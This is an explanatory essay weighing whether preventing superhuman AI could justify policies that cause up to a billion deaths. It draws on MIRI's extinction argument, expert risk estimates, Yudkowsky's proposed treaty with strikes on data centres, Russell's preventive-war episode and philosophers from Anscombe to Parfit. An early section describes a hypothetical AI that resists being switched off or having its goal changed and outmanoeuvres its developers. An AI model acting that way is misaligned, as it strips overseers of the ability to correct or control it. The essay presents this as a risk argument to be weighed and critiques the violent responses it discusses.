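# Whether preventing superhuman AI could justify policies that accept up to a billion deaths

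## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Superhuman AI, also called superintelligence, is an AI system that surpasses the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody has built one, but several large companies are trying to. Some researchers believe that if any of them succeeds, the system will probably kill everyone. Others think this is unlikely, or that the claim is too vague to assess.

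If someone believes that superhuman AI would kill more than eight billion people, almost any policy that prevented it can seem less harmful to them, even one that killed a great many people. The question is whether that person may support such a policy or help carry it out.

The term "billion threshold" here means the view that a policy that prevents superhuman AI is acceptable if it causes fewer than a billion deaths. The view is a test case, regardless of who might hold it. It does not specify which deaths count or who may cause them, so anyone who accepts it has to answer both questions. Critics have to say whether the number is too high or whether no number of deaths should serve as a threshold.

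### Why some researchers expect extinction

*The Problem* (2025) is a short version of the argument from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have studied the control of advanced AI for two decades. MIRI first observes that once computers can do a mental task, they rarely stop at the human level. The program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to playing far better than any person in three days. A system with that kind of advantage in science and engineering could also redesign itself. To finish a long and difficult task, a system has to keep pursuing its objective despite obstacles, and for nearly any objective, those obstacles include people who might switch it off or change its goal. This doesn't require malice, just as a chess program plays to win without any feelings about its opponent. The danger would shrink if developers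 could reliably give a system the right goals, but MIRI argues that they cannot. Engineers train a system until its behaviour looks right rather than writing its goals line by line, and the result may only roughly match the goal they intended. Evolution similarly selected humans for producing offspring, but left them with a taste for sugar that now draws them to junk food. Developers normally correct such faults by trial and error, but they might not get a second attempt with a system that can outmanoeuvre them.

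Estimates of how likely this is vary. MIRI's research leadership gives one of the highest. *He who fights monsters... and AI*, a New Humanist essay on the politics of fear, collects several lower ones. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reported another, which Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at the AI company Anthropic, gave in September 2026.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | Source |
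|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leadership, 2025 | above 90% | extinction, without an aggressive near-term policy response | MIRI |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer, April 2024 | above 50% | "the existential threat" | MIRI |
| Hinton, on another occasion | 10% | AI wiping out humanity within 30 years, without strong regulation | New Humanist |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | AI going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" | New Humanist |
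| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | above 10% | extinction within 10 years | Scripps News |
| Survey of AI experts, 2023 | 5% (median) | extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years, if superhuman AI arrives | New Humanist |
| Yann LeCun, then at Meta | below the odds of an asteroid strike | AI wiping out humanity | New Humanist |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. Amodei's wording covers disasters that leave survivors, and the survey combines extinction with a future in which people survive but permanently lose control. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an openly speculative piece, separates the two. It suggests that whether an AI takeover would kill 25 percent of people in expectation or 90 percent should make little difference to what most people do about the risk. But the difference matters a great deal for the billion-death threshold.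 A quarter of humanity is about two billion people, and a policy that killed nearly a billion to prevent two billion deaths would be much harder to justify than one that killed as many to prevent extinction.

Some critics reject the numbers altogether. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, calls such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech* (2026). Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that a claim is scientific only if evidence could disprove it. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026) makes a related complaint, arguing at length that people should examine the actual pathways to catastrophe before they attach a probability to it. Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, examined one pathway in the Scripps News article. He doubts that an AI system could easily turn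 the design of a lethal virus into a working virus, because so many physical steps have to go right.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who takes the danger seriously, has an answer to this. *Doomsday tech* reports his remark that chimpanzees could probably not list the ways humans might wipe them out. This is a fair point about the limits of imagination, but it also implies that nobody can check the claim in detail beforehand, which is close to Khlaaf's objection. That matters because a government that ordered a lethal policy could often foresee its victims quite well, while its estimate of the danger would rest on contested judgement.

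### Consequentialism, deontology and constraints

Suppose, though, that someone is convinced. What follows depends on their view of ethics.

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on how good its results are. A consequentialist who is certain that superhuman AI would cause extinction can easily justify accepting a billion deaths to prevent it, since a billion deaths are fewer than eight billion. The calculation is harder if extinction is uncertain. Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results. The essay *Deontology for Consequentialists* explains that a consequentialist judges an act by what happens after it, while a deontologist judges it by facts already in place when the agent acts, such as a promise, the rights of the person affected, the agent's intention, or the kind of act it is. A deontologist might therefore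 refuse to lie even when the lie would prevent a catastrophe.

A rule of this sort is a deontological constraint, or deontological bar: a rule against a kind of act, such as killing the innocent, that good results do not ordinarily override. The word "ordinarily" hides a disagreement. Threshold deontologists think that a constraint gives way once breaking it would prevent enough harm, while defenders of a categorical prohibition allow no exception, however much is said to be at stake. (The billion threshold is a different sort of limit, because it caps the harm that a policy may cause.)

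People can also arrive at a firm rule by thinking about results. Scott Alexander, in *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), gives the example of assassinating an elected leader whose bad policies will kill thousands. Some gun owner always thinks the current leader is that bad, so without a rule against assassination, every leader would face constant attempts, and the country would either collapse or become a security state. People who correctly foresee a good outcome are far outnumbered by those who wrongly think they have foreseen one.

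A consequentialist's rule against killing may forbid the same acts as a deontologist's, but *Deontology for Consequentialists* warns against treating the two rules as the same for that reason. They differ in what would lead a person to give them up. If someone could prove that a particular killing would save the world, a consequentialist would have less reason to keep the rule. Someone whose rule rests on the victim's right not to be killed would have no such reason to abandon it, unless they also believe that rights can be overridden when the stakes are high enough. Much of the dispute over AI depends on which kind of rule people mean when they say that violence is out of the question.

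### Four ways to accept deaths

A consequentialist can judge a policy by the number of deaths alone, but almost everyone else will want to know how those deaths came about. "Accepting deaths" can mean at least four things.

A policy may use killing as the means to its goal. For example, a government might kill AI researchers so that nobody can continue their work. Their deaths would make the plan succeed, and it would fail if they escaped.

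A government might destroy a forbidden data centre knowing that the strike will also kill some people who live next door. Their deaths are a side effect, because the plan would work just as well if they were away. According to the doctrine of double effect, causing harm as a foreseen side effect may be permissible where intending the same harm would not be. But the doctrine also requires the good that the agent aims at to be proportionate to the harm. Someone who defends the strike this way therefore still has to argue about numbers, and the billion threshold becomes a claim about how many deaths would be proportionate to preventing superhuman AI.

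A state can also run the risk that somebody else will do the killing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gives an example in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026). North Korea, which may have around 50 nuclear bombs, steals AI chips and builds a data centre that nobody supervises. Diplomacy fails, and the powers that have banned superhuman AI destroy the site with conventional weapons. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would retaliate with a nuclear strike, but he does not think that the possibility should protect the data centre. (An earlier answer of his went further, at least on the second-hand account of Schneider-Joseph, an online commenter, who describes him as willing to accept actual nuclear devastation to prevent such an AI, though not as advocating a first strike.)

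The billion-death threshold is ambiguous when a policy's death toll is uncertain. For example, a strike might have a 1 in 100 chance of starting a war that would kill five billion people. Its expected toll, averaged over all the outcomes, is 0.01 × 5 billion, or 50 million deaths. That is well below the threshold, but the war itself would kill five times as many people as the threshold allows. A supporter of the threshold has to decide whether it applies to the expected toll, which would permit the strike, or to the worst outcome, which would rule it out.

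Finally, a policy can lead to deaths by delaying AI. If superhuman AI would cure diseases and slow ageing, people will die during any delay who would otherwise have lived. In 2025, Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) replies that one could equally maintain that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". The essay *Guys I might be an e/acc* (short for "effective accelerationist", a supporter of faster AI development) estimates that a pause would raise total expected deaths by 200 million, from 3.2 billion to 3.4 billion, but halve the chance of humanity ceasing to exist, from 10 percent to 5. The inputs are one person's guesses. If they are roughly right and such deaths count, even a pause enforced without violence would account for a fifth of the billion deaths.

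Many deontologists distinguish doing harm from allowing it, and hold that killing a person is worse than failing to save one. A ban on superhuman AI doesn't fit neatly into either category. A government that declined to fund the research would be failing to help, but a government that bans it stops other people from building something that might help. This is closer to blocking an ambulance than to refusing to drive one, though most people would still consider it very different from killing someone directly.

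### Who would be acting

The same number of deaths can also be judged differently depending on who causes them. A lone individual has no public authority to use force, and nobody tests his reasoning before he acts on it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky adds the practical objection that such violence would not work, because other people would replace any executive or researcher who was removed, and rival firms would buy the chips that a ruined company no longer bought. He also argues that stopping 5 percent of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than save 5 percent of humanity.

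A state acting alone can ban the work on its own territory and punish anyone who continues, as it does with other crimes. But a superhuman AI in a foreign data centre would be just as deadly as one at home. To remove the danger by itself, the state would have to threaten countries that never agreed to its ban with preventive force, meaning force against a danger that is expected but not yet imminent.

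Yudkowsky therefore wants states to act together. Under the treaty he favours, governments would gather the specialised chips that large AI systems need into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. They would clearly warn everyone that they would strike data centres outside the system, but only after diplomacy had failed. He argues that this differs from private violence because people can predict lawful force and avoid it by following the rule.

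Some commenters on the essay disagreed. One cited the English Civil War, in which Parliament fought Charles I in the name of norms that the Crown was breaking. On this view, force can be principled without coming from the established state, and a state can be as capricious as a mob. Another, who lives in Russia, described laws so broad that everyone breaks them and nobody can stay safe by obeying. These replies weaken the claim that force is predictable merely because a government uses it, but they do not show that an individual could stop AI.

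Yudkowsky's test also raises a difficulty for the treaty itself. The leaders of a country that defies the ban can avoid the strike by shutting down the data centre, but the people who live beside it cannot shut it down, and neither can the people in any city that a government might attack in retaliation.

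## 1945–2000: philosophers on killing many to prevent something worse

### Russell's ultimatum

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bertrand Russell, the British philosopher, expected the Soviet Union to build its own before long. He feared that a war between two nuclear powers would destroy civilisation, and he thought that only a world government with its own armed force could prevent such a war. For several years he argued that the West should use its temporary advantage to make the Soviet Union accept such a government.

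Scholars still dispute exactly what Russell recommended, partly because he later gave several different accounts of it. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, reviewed the record and distinguished three positions that critics had conflated. The first is that the West should simply attack. The second is that it should attack unless the Soviet Union agrees to international controls, and expect it to agree. The third is that the West should make the same demand but expect a refusal, in which case the policy still leads to war, though less directly.

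In public, Russell always attached conditions to war with the Soviet Union. In a private letter of 1 September 1945, he told his friend Gamel Brenan that the world could be saved only if America made war on Russia within two years and founded a world empire with the atomic bomb. He added that he "should not dream of advocating" it. The next month he published a milder plan in the magazine *Cavalcade*. The West would form a confederation and press the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviet leaders still refused after time to reflect, war would be justified, so long as the West could win without exhausting itself, the world government was democratic, and the aim was a system in which wars were less likely. In December 1947 he put the message to Moscow more bluntly, as a demand to join the alliance or "we shall go to war with you". He was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce".

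Russell's confidence in the threat faded in 1948. Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February, and the Soviet Union kept rejecting the Baruch Plan, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. In March Russell still supported the threat but offered "no opinion" on whether it would work. In May he wrote to Walter Marseille, a psychiatrist in Berkeley, that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. He predicted in the letter, which Blitz quotes in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, that such a war would leave western Europe "lost to civilization for centuries", but he thought it would be worth fighting "even at such a price". Of all his statements, this one comes closest to the reasoning behind the billion threshold, because he expected enormous harm and accepted it.

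Much of that harm would have fallen on western Europeans, who would have had little say in an American ultimatum. *Europe's Fate in New War*, a newspaper report of October 1947, reports that Russell told an audience in Amsterdam that western Europeans might soon be "helpless victims of a conflict of giants". If war came after Russia had a store of atomic bombs, he expected Russian troops to occupy the Continent while America bombed it.

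Russell got into the most trouble for an answer he gave in November 1948, after a talk at Westminster School in London. Asked what chance Britain had of surviving another war, he listed three possibilities "if the present aggressive Russian policy was persisted in". The West could fight before Russia had atomic bombs and win fairly quickly, fight afterwards and win amid frightful destruction, or submit. He dismissed submission and said the choice between the other two seemed clear. Nigel Lawson, then a pupil at the school and later Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, remembered this as a call for a nuclear strike. Blitz replies that Lawson had forgotten the "if", and that in the talk itself Russell recommended strengthening the Western alliance in the hope that there would be no war.

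### What he denied, and what he admitted

About a week after the talk, Russell denied having urged immediate war. In 1951 he wrote to the *New Statesman* that he had once hoped threats might induce the Russians to accept the Baruch Plan. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war "a Communist invention". In 1959 a BBC interviewer asked whether he had advocated a preventive war against Soviet Russia, and he answered that it was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it. When a reader pointed out the contradiction, Russell said he had completely forgotten the policy when he made the 1953 denial.

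Perkins finds this hard to believe, because the 1953 letter referred readers to the 1951 letter, in which Russell had described the policy himself. He suspects that Russell had forgotten only the letter to Marseille, and that after it appeared in print in 1954, Russell preferred to admit to the milder position. Blitz thinks that critics wore Russell down until he misdescribed his own views. Either way, the early denials were roughly accurate if "preventive war" means an attack without an ultimatum. The autobiography is less reliable, because it mentions only two statements, both from 1948, and leaves out the years when Russell argued for the threat most often.

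Blitz concludes that Russell did not advocate preventive war, because he meant the threat of war to prevent war. Blitz contrasts him with the mathematician John von Neumann, whom he considers a real advocate and who reportedly asked why America should not bomb the Russians today if it was going to bomb them tomorrow. Perkins answered that he did not much care about the label, as long as readers understood that Russell wanted the West to fight unless the Soviet Union gave way. The label did matter to some of Russell's contemporaries. Bone records that in 1950 the Cambridge University Labour Club, of which Russell was president, voted 28 to 8 to condemn his statements "on the desirability of a preventive war".

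For most of the period Russell expected to get world government without a war, which makes his position less harsh than von Neumann's. He still faces the question of whether the war would have been right, because anyone who supports an ultimatum has to be willing to accept what happens if the other side refuses. Russell acknowledged this in the BBC interview, when he said that nobody can threaten without being prepared to have their bluff called, and his letter to Marseille shows that he was willing to accept that outcome.

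### How the forecast turned out

The ultimatum rested on a comparison between a smaller war soon and a larger one later. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that a war before the Soviet Union had the bomb would kill 20 million people, that a war afterwards would kill 200 million, and that the Soviet leaders were as likely to reject the ultimatum as to accept it. If the ultimatum prevents the later war either way, it leads to an average of 0.5 × 20 million, or 10 million, deaths. The average for doing nothing is 200 million multiplied by the chance of a later war. In the early 1950s Russell put the odds of war at six to four, which would make that average 120 million. Because the later war would be so much deadlier, the ultimatum leads to fewer deaths on average whenever the chance of that war is above 5 percent, so even a badly wrong forecast could seem to justify risking the smaller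 war.

The later war did not come. In September 1949 the West learned that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb, and within a few years both sides had hydrogen bombs. Blitz compares what followed with an April 1948 article in which Russell listed six possible futures. Russell most wanted the world to divide into two stable blocs but thought this unlikely, and he thought it highly improbable that Russia would return to capitalism. The world was divided into two blocs for about forty years, and then Soviet communism collapsed.

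This doesn't prove that the danger was small. A 60 percent chance of war leaves a 40 percent chance of peace, and the two powers came close to war over Cuba in 1962. But Russell's Westminster answer was flawed because it offered only submission or one of two kinds of war if Soviet policy did not change. He left out peaceful coexistence, even though, as Perkins observes, he had sketched something like it in 1945. If the West had fought in 1948, nobody would have learned that coexistence was possible, and the survivors might well have thought the forecast sound.

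No one tested Russell's belief that the Russians would yield. The American diplomat George Kennan, who favored patient containment of Soviet power, warned that public threats could leave the Kremlin unable to back down even when that was the sensible choice. Blitz counts it as a weakness that Russell never publicly debated strategists such as Kennan. The American government also considered a preventive war and rejected it in NSC-68, its main strategy paper of April 1950. Its officials thought that a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" at home, and that after such a victory it would be hard to build a satisfactory international order, which was the purpose of Russell's plan.

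Russell dropped the policy once its expected results had changed. By the mid-1950s he was campaigning for nuclear disarmament, and he defended the change by pointing out that circumstances were different, as one would expect of a consequentialist. Some of his contemporaries thought that killing civilians should never have depended on circumstances.

### The case for an absolute ban

In 1956 Oxford University decided to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who as president of the United States had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe tried to stop it and failed. Anscombe (1956), in *Mr. Truman’s Degree*, based her objection on the principle that choosing to kill the innocent as a means to one's ends is always murder. By "innocent" she meant "not harming" rather than of good character, so the word covers prisoners, children and a farmer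 whose wheat may end up feeding soldiers. A conscript may be blameless, but the enemy may attack him while he is under arms. When he surrenders, he becomes innocent in her sense.

Anscombe agreed that, given the conditions in 1945, the atomic bombs had probably saved a huge number of lives, because the Allies would otherwise have invaded Japan. But the Allies had done much to create those conditions by insisting on unconditional surrender and disregarding signs that Japan wanted to negotiate. When leaders say they must choose between a massacre and something worse, it is worth checking whether they ruled out the other choices themselves.

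Anscombe's ban would stand even if he had not. She imagined an opponent asking whether she would boil one baby to save a thousand people from disaster, or a million if a thousand were not enough. She thought people who had never heard this kind of argument could hardly believe anyone made it. Raising the number to eight billion would not have changed her mind. *(Anscombe on) Absolute Prohibitions* (2019) quotes a later essay in which she lists choosing to kill the innocent among the acts forbidden "for any purpose, however good".

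Anscombe was not a pacifist. She thought a state may order deliberate killing when it must stop rioters or attackers and can do so only by fighting them. She also accepted that an army which attacks munitions factories as carefully as it can will certainly kill some innocent people, and that this is not murder. This permission lapses if the attackers are unscrupulous about the likely deaths, or if they can reach their target only by aiming at something that contains large numbers of innocent people. As a possible example, she printed a letter from a Dutch correspondent, who wrote that the English had bombed the dykes of Zeeland and drowned the people who lived there. Anscombe added that the purpose was to trap some fleeing German soldiers. She allowed private individuals even less, holding that a person who kills an attacker in self-defence ought to do so only by accident, and that aiming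 to kill is murderous even then. On her view, a private citizen who sets out to kill someone to avert a catastrophe is a murderer, even if his forecast is accurate.

Anscombe mostly asserted the ban and explained where it applies. In *War and Massacre* (1972), written during the Vietnam War, the American philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to explain why anyone should accept it. He used the word "absolutism" for what this report calls a categorical prohibition. An absolutist may care about results and try to bring about good ones, but may not murder anybody to get them.

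Nagel's absolutist follows a rule about what he does to people. It does not require that his choices never result in the deaths of innocent people, since no one could follow such a rule. If a doctor has medicine for only one of two patients, one will die whatever the doctor does, but the doctor has not killed that patient. The absolutist also does not believe that murder is simply the worst event that can occur, because he would then have to commit one murder whenever it prevented two. Nagel admits that this position is odd, because the absolutist may have to let the greater evil happen when he could have chosen the lesser.

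Critics often say that a person who refuses on these grounds keeps his own hands clean while everyone else suffers for it. Nagel answers that murder can dirty a person's hands only if murder is already wrong, so the wish for clean hands cannot be why it is forbidden. He also argues that if killing were justified, the person who did it would keep his integrity.

Nagel's own explanation starts from the idea that hostility in a fight must be aimed at the person who poses the threat, and at whatever it is about that person that poses it. On this view, a soldier may fire a machine gun at a man who is throwing grenades at him, but may not shoot the man's wife and children, who are standing nearby, to distract him. Nagel calls shooting them Hiroshima on a smaller scale, since the Allies attacked the Japanese government through people who threatened nobody.

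Nagel links this to what one could say to the victim. A rescuer at a shipwreck can tell the person she leaves behind that she has to save the others, but nobody could reasonably tell the people of Hiroshima that burning them was necessary to give their government an incentive to surrender. Nagel concedes that a utilitarian would be willing to say it, but he thinks that such a justification is really addressed to the world at large, while someone who treats a person horribly owes a justification to that person in particular.

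Human extinction complicates this test. Most of the victims of Hiroshima would have lived if Truman had held back, whereas people killed to prevent extinction would have died anyway if the catastrophe had come. A government could at least tell them that, but the justification would be much weaker if the chance of extinction were 10 percent, because the victims would then probably have lived. Even if extinction were otherwise certain, a bystander would not be the source of the danger, so killing him would still break Nagel's rule that hostility must be directed at its true object.

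Nagel thought the doctrine of double effect could not settle every case. He described an air force that bombs a village of a hundred people because it believes twenty of them are guerrillas. A critic can say it killed the whole village as a means of killing the guerrillas. The air force can reply that its means was bombing the area, and that the civilians died as a side effect. Nagel thought it obvious that the pilots slaughtered the civilians, however they describe it. A strike on a building in the middle of a city would raise the same difficulty.

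### When the alternative is a catastrophe

Nagel defended the ban, but he allowed that it may become impossible to keep when the reasons for breaking it are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". Extinction is weighty enough, but forecasts that AI will cause it are not extremely certain, since experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more.

Even where both conditions hold, Nagel denies that the killing is justified, though the agent may have no choice except to do something terrible. Pomona College's *Nagel’s absolutism*, a set of teaching notes, uses Nagel's phrase "moral blind alley" for a situation in which a person does wrong whether he acts or refrains. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, since it seems unfair that someone should be in the wrong whatever he does. Nagel's view also offers no guidance to an official who has to decide. But if Nagel is right, the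 official cannot assume that a large enough number of lives saved settles the matter and leaves nothing to regret.

Robert Nozick gave constraints their best-known modern form in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He treated rights as "side constraints", which limit how anybody may pursue any goal. If the goal were instead to minimize violations of rights, a person would have to violate one person's rights whenever doing so prevented two violations elsewhere. His reason for favoring constraints was that each person has only one life and gets no larger life in return for a sacrifice made for others. In a footnote, he wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question of whether the constraints still hold if breaking them would avert a "catastrophic moral horror".

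In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the American political theorist Michael Walzer argued that a state may override the ban on attacking civilians in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he took from Winston Churchill. The danger must be both imminent and extreme, by which he meant far worse than ordinary defeat. Imminent defeat alone therefore does not entitle a government to massacre civilians. Walzer thought a Nazi victory would have been extreme enough because it threatened everything decent in human life.

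Walzer's example is Britain's decision to bomb German cities. In late 1940 France had fallen, neither the Soviet Union nor the United States was in the war, and bombers were Britain's only means of hurting Germany directly. They were too inaccurate to reliably hit anything smaller than a city. A British study in 1941 found that only about a third of the crews who believed they had attacked their target had dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Walzer concludes that bombing cities may have been defensible while Britain stood alone. By 1942 Britain had powerful allies and the emergency was passing, yet the bombing grew until 1945, and most of the German civilians it killed died after this justification had ceased to apply.

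Even on a sympathetic reading, then, the British continued the policy long after the emergency that might have justified it had ended. Walzer thinks they bear guilt for the earlier period too. Like Nagel, he holds that leaders who override the ban in a supreme emergency are still guilty for what they have done.

Imminence is the harder test for anyone who wants to prevent a distant disaster. It has been used in law since at least the 1840s, when the American statesman Daniel Webster disputed Britain's claim to have sunk the ship *Caroline* in self-defence, insisting that the danger must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Russell's war would have failed both Webster's test and Walzer's, because he wanted the West to act years before the Soviet Union could have attacked with atomic weapons. Supporters of military strikes on data centres would later face the same difficulty.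 They can reply that by the time the danger from a superhuman AI was imminent, it would be too late to act. Russell made the same argument for acting before 1949, but it turned out not to be too late after that.

### Threshold deontology

Walzer's exception depends on judging a whole situation, but other philosophers have tried to state the exception as a general rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* cites the legal philosopher Michael Moore for the standard version, in which a moral constraint holds until keeping it would be disastrous enough, and then consequentialism applies. On this view, if the threshold lies somewhere between two lives and a thousand, an official may not torture an innocent person to save two people but may do so to save a thousand.

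Threshold deontology is attractive because its adherents can condemn almost every real proposal to kill innocent people without committing themselves to letting everyone die. The alternatives are uncomfortable. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish", but few people would say the same about a danger that might really end the world. Bernard Williams thought that morality doesn't apply to such horrors and that people in them just act, which leaves them without guidance when they most need it.

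In a later passage, Nagel suggested that killing an innocent person is impermissible unless it prevents some very large evil, "say the deaths of fifty innocent people". He gave no reason for setting the threshold at fifty, and Ellis (1992), in *Deontology and the Arbitrary*, argues that nobody could give one.

Anthony Ellis imagines terrorists who will kill their hostages unless someone murders an innocent person. In Act 1 there is one hostage, in Act 2 there are two, and so on up to Act 400. A threshold deontologist thinks that Act 1 is wrong and Act 400 is right, so there must be some number of hostages at which the murder becomes right. No one can specify that number without being arbitrary, but the difference between right and wrong surely cannot be arbitrary. These claims cannot all be true.

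Ellis argues that the trouble comes from trying to weigh two things that have no common measure. He contrasts the case with speed limits. A driver taking a heart attack patient to hospital may have a good excuse for speeding, and people can discuss how good it is because the speed limit and the excuse are both about protecting life. But if murder is wrong in itself, whatever its results, as a deontologist holds, it is unclear how many good results would be needed to balance its wrongness.

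Some deontologists say that a wise person will judge each case on its merits. Ellis calls this a bluff, because judgement must be based on something, and no one has said what. Others say that there is an exact threshold, but we don't know what it is. Ellis finds it bizarre to suppose that some undiscovered fact about the deaths of 27 people makes 27 the threshold, since it is unclear what more we could learn about those deaths to settle the question.

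A more popular reply is that the threshold is vague. Some men are certainly bald, even though no exact number of hairs separates them from men with full heads of hair. Similarly, Act 1 could be clearly wrong and Act 400 clearly right, with a gradual change in between. Anscombe would have strongly rejected this conclusion, but she made a point that supports the reply. In defending her distinction between murdering innocent people and killing them by accident in an attack, she called it absurd to refuse to draw any line just because nobody can draw an exact one.

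Ellis grants that the change might be gradual, but argues that if it is arbitrary to put the turning point at 57, it is just as arbitrary to put it somewhere between 50 and 60. People agree roughly where red shades into orange, and that settles where the boundary is, but agreement cannot settle a moral question in the same way, because a person has to be able to ask whether everyone around her is wrong.

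This is a good objection to anyone who names a number, or even a range. It is weaker against someone who claims only that killing one person to save one is wrong and that killing one to save a billion is not. She may be more certain of both judgements than of any premise in Ellis's argument. Ellis himself says that the middle ground may seem more certain than either of the theories it lies between. His solution is to model morality on law. Legislators can use their aim to find a reasonable range, then pick a point within it arbitrarily, as they do with many legal limits. The drawback is that murder would no longer be wrong purely in itself. The ban would be justified by its purpose, as it is for people who defend strict rules because human beings make mistakes.

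Larry Alexander, another legal philosopher, raised a different objection to the view. In his example, the threshold is 1,000 lives and 999 people are in danger. An official could save them all by killing one innocent bystander, but he may not, because the number in danger is one short of the threshold. If a stranger then takes a wrong turn and joins the 999, the official may kill the bystander, who has done nothing and would suffer the same wrong as before. The official could even pull the stranger into danger himself to reach 1,000, then kill the bystander and save everyone else, including the stranger.

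A defender of the threshold can block the last step by not counting anyone whom the official endangered on purpose, which seems reasonable because deontologists already care about how a situation came about. A stranger who is in danger by chance is harder to deal with. If the threshold is vague, no single extra person makes the whole difference, but each makes some difference. A bystander could then fairly complain that his right to live depends on how many strangers happen to be nearby.

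### Thresholds set by ratio

A fixed threshold has another defect, which matters more when the numbers are large. If saving 1,000 people lifts the ban, the rule does not determine how many people the official may then kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that threshold deontologists have not agreed on how to reason past the threshold. Straightforward consequentialism would allow him to kill 900 people to save 1,000.

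One remedy is a sliding scale, on which a worse wrong needs a greater benefit to justify it. Stepping on a snail takes less justification than stepping on a baby. If the wrong of killing grows in proportion to the number killed, the scale becomes a ratio. At 1,000 to one, an official would have to save at least 1,000 people to justify killing one, and at least 900,000 to justify killing 900.

The ratio stops an official from treating the first 1,000 lives saved as permission for everything that follows. It does not answer Ellis, who can ask why the ratio is 1,000 and not 900, or Alexander, because a stranger can still bring the total to the required number by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a sliding scale may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that gives extra weight to what the agent himself does. A consequentialist who counted each death he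 caused as 1,000 ordinary deaths would kill in nearly the same cases. A deontologist might accept this and still say that his reasons differ, since he is thinking of what he owes the victim. But once a number can outweigh what he owes the victim, his opponents can always argue from larger numbers, and an absolutist would say that this is what is wrong with having a threshold.

### A minimum and a maximum

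Despite its resemblance to threshold deontology, which sets a minimum on the harm prevented, the billion threshold sets a maximum on the harm done. Its supporters assume that preventing superhuman AI is important enough to justify some deaths, and then limit how many.

The two tests can give opposite answers. A threshold deontologist might say that nobody may deliberately kill innocent people unless this saves at least a million others. Suppose a government learns that a superhuman AI, if completed, will kill 600,000 people before its developers regain control, and that the only way to prevent this is to kill 50,000 innocent people whom the AI would not have killed. The deontologist forbids the policy because it would save fewer than a million people, but the billion threshold permits it because it would kill far fewer than a billion.

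Now suppose the AI would kill all eight billion people, and the only way to stop it is to kill 1.5 billion of them. The 6.5 billion survivors far exceed the minimum of a million, but the deaths exceed the maximum.

| What the AI would do | Innocent people killed to stop it | Others saved | Minimum of 1 million saved | Maximum of 1 billion killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill 600,000 people | 50,000 | 600,000 | fails | passes |
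| Kill everyone | 1.5 billion | 6.5 billion | passes | fails |

Someone could adopt both tests at once, but they would still leave out much of what the philosophers in this dispute cared about. An official could apply both without considering whether the deaths are a means or a side effect, whether the danger is imminent, or whether he could achieve the same result by killing ten people or nobody. Ellis's objection also applies to the maximum as much as to any minimum, since a supporter would have to explain why 999 million deaths are acceptable and 1,001 million are not.

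A ratio combines the two tests and shows how permissive the figure of a billion is. If a policy kills one billion of the world's eight billion people and saves the other seven, it saves seven people for each one it kills. Nagel's fifty was a threshold for a single killing, and he did not propose it as a ratio. Used as one, it would allow at most about 157 million killings (8 billion divided by 51) to save the rest of humanity. At 1,000 to one, the limit is about 8 million. These limits assume that extinction is otherwise certain, and they shrink as it becomes less likely. Accepting a billion deaths at fifty to one requires counting many billions of people not yet born among the saved.

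## 1984–2026: why extinction is counted as far worse than a billion deaths

The usual argument for counting people not yet born starts from a comparison by the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he asked readers to consider three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the people alive, and one that kills all of them. Each is worse than the one before, and Parfit asked which of the two steps is bigger.

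Parfit expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people than between that war and extinction. In a world of 8.2 billion people, the war would kill about 8.1 billion, and extinction would kill only the remaining 82 million. Parfit thought the second difference was "very much greater", because the 82 million survivors could continue human history, while extinction would end it. Civilization began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. If that whole possible history were a single day, less than a second of it would have passed.

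He wrote that two groups would agree with him for different reasons. Classical utilitarians want the greatest possible sum of happiness, and extinction would remove nearly all of it. The second group cares little about that sum but values science, art and progress towards a just world, and expects the highest achievements to come in future centuries. For a utilitarian, extinction is twice as bad if twice as many happy people would have lived. Someone in the second group can consider it a terrible loss without measuring it in lives.

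Parfit ranked outcomes without claiming that anyone may start the lesser war to prevent the greater one. A deontologist can accept his ranking and still refuse to kill. A consequentialist finds it harder to separate which outcome is worse from what one may do. If going from 99 percent dead to extinction is ten times as bad as going from peace to 99 percent dead, a war that is certain to kill 99 percent of humanity is better than a 10 percent chance of extinction.

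### Bostrom's estimates of the future

Nick Bostrom made the size of the future central to the argument. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he argued that each year of delay in settling other stars is an enormous loss if all the people who could live there count, but that improving humanity's chance of getting there matters more than getting there sooner. If the future could last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth about ten million years of delay. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes his advice to utilitarians that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

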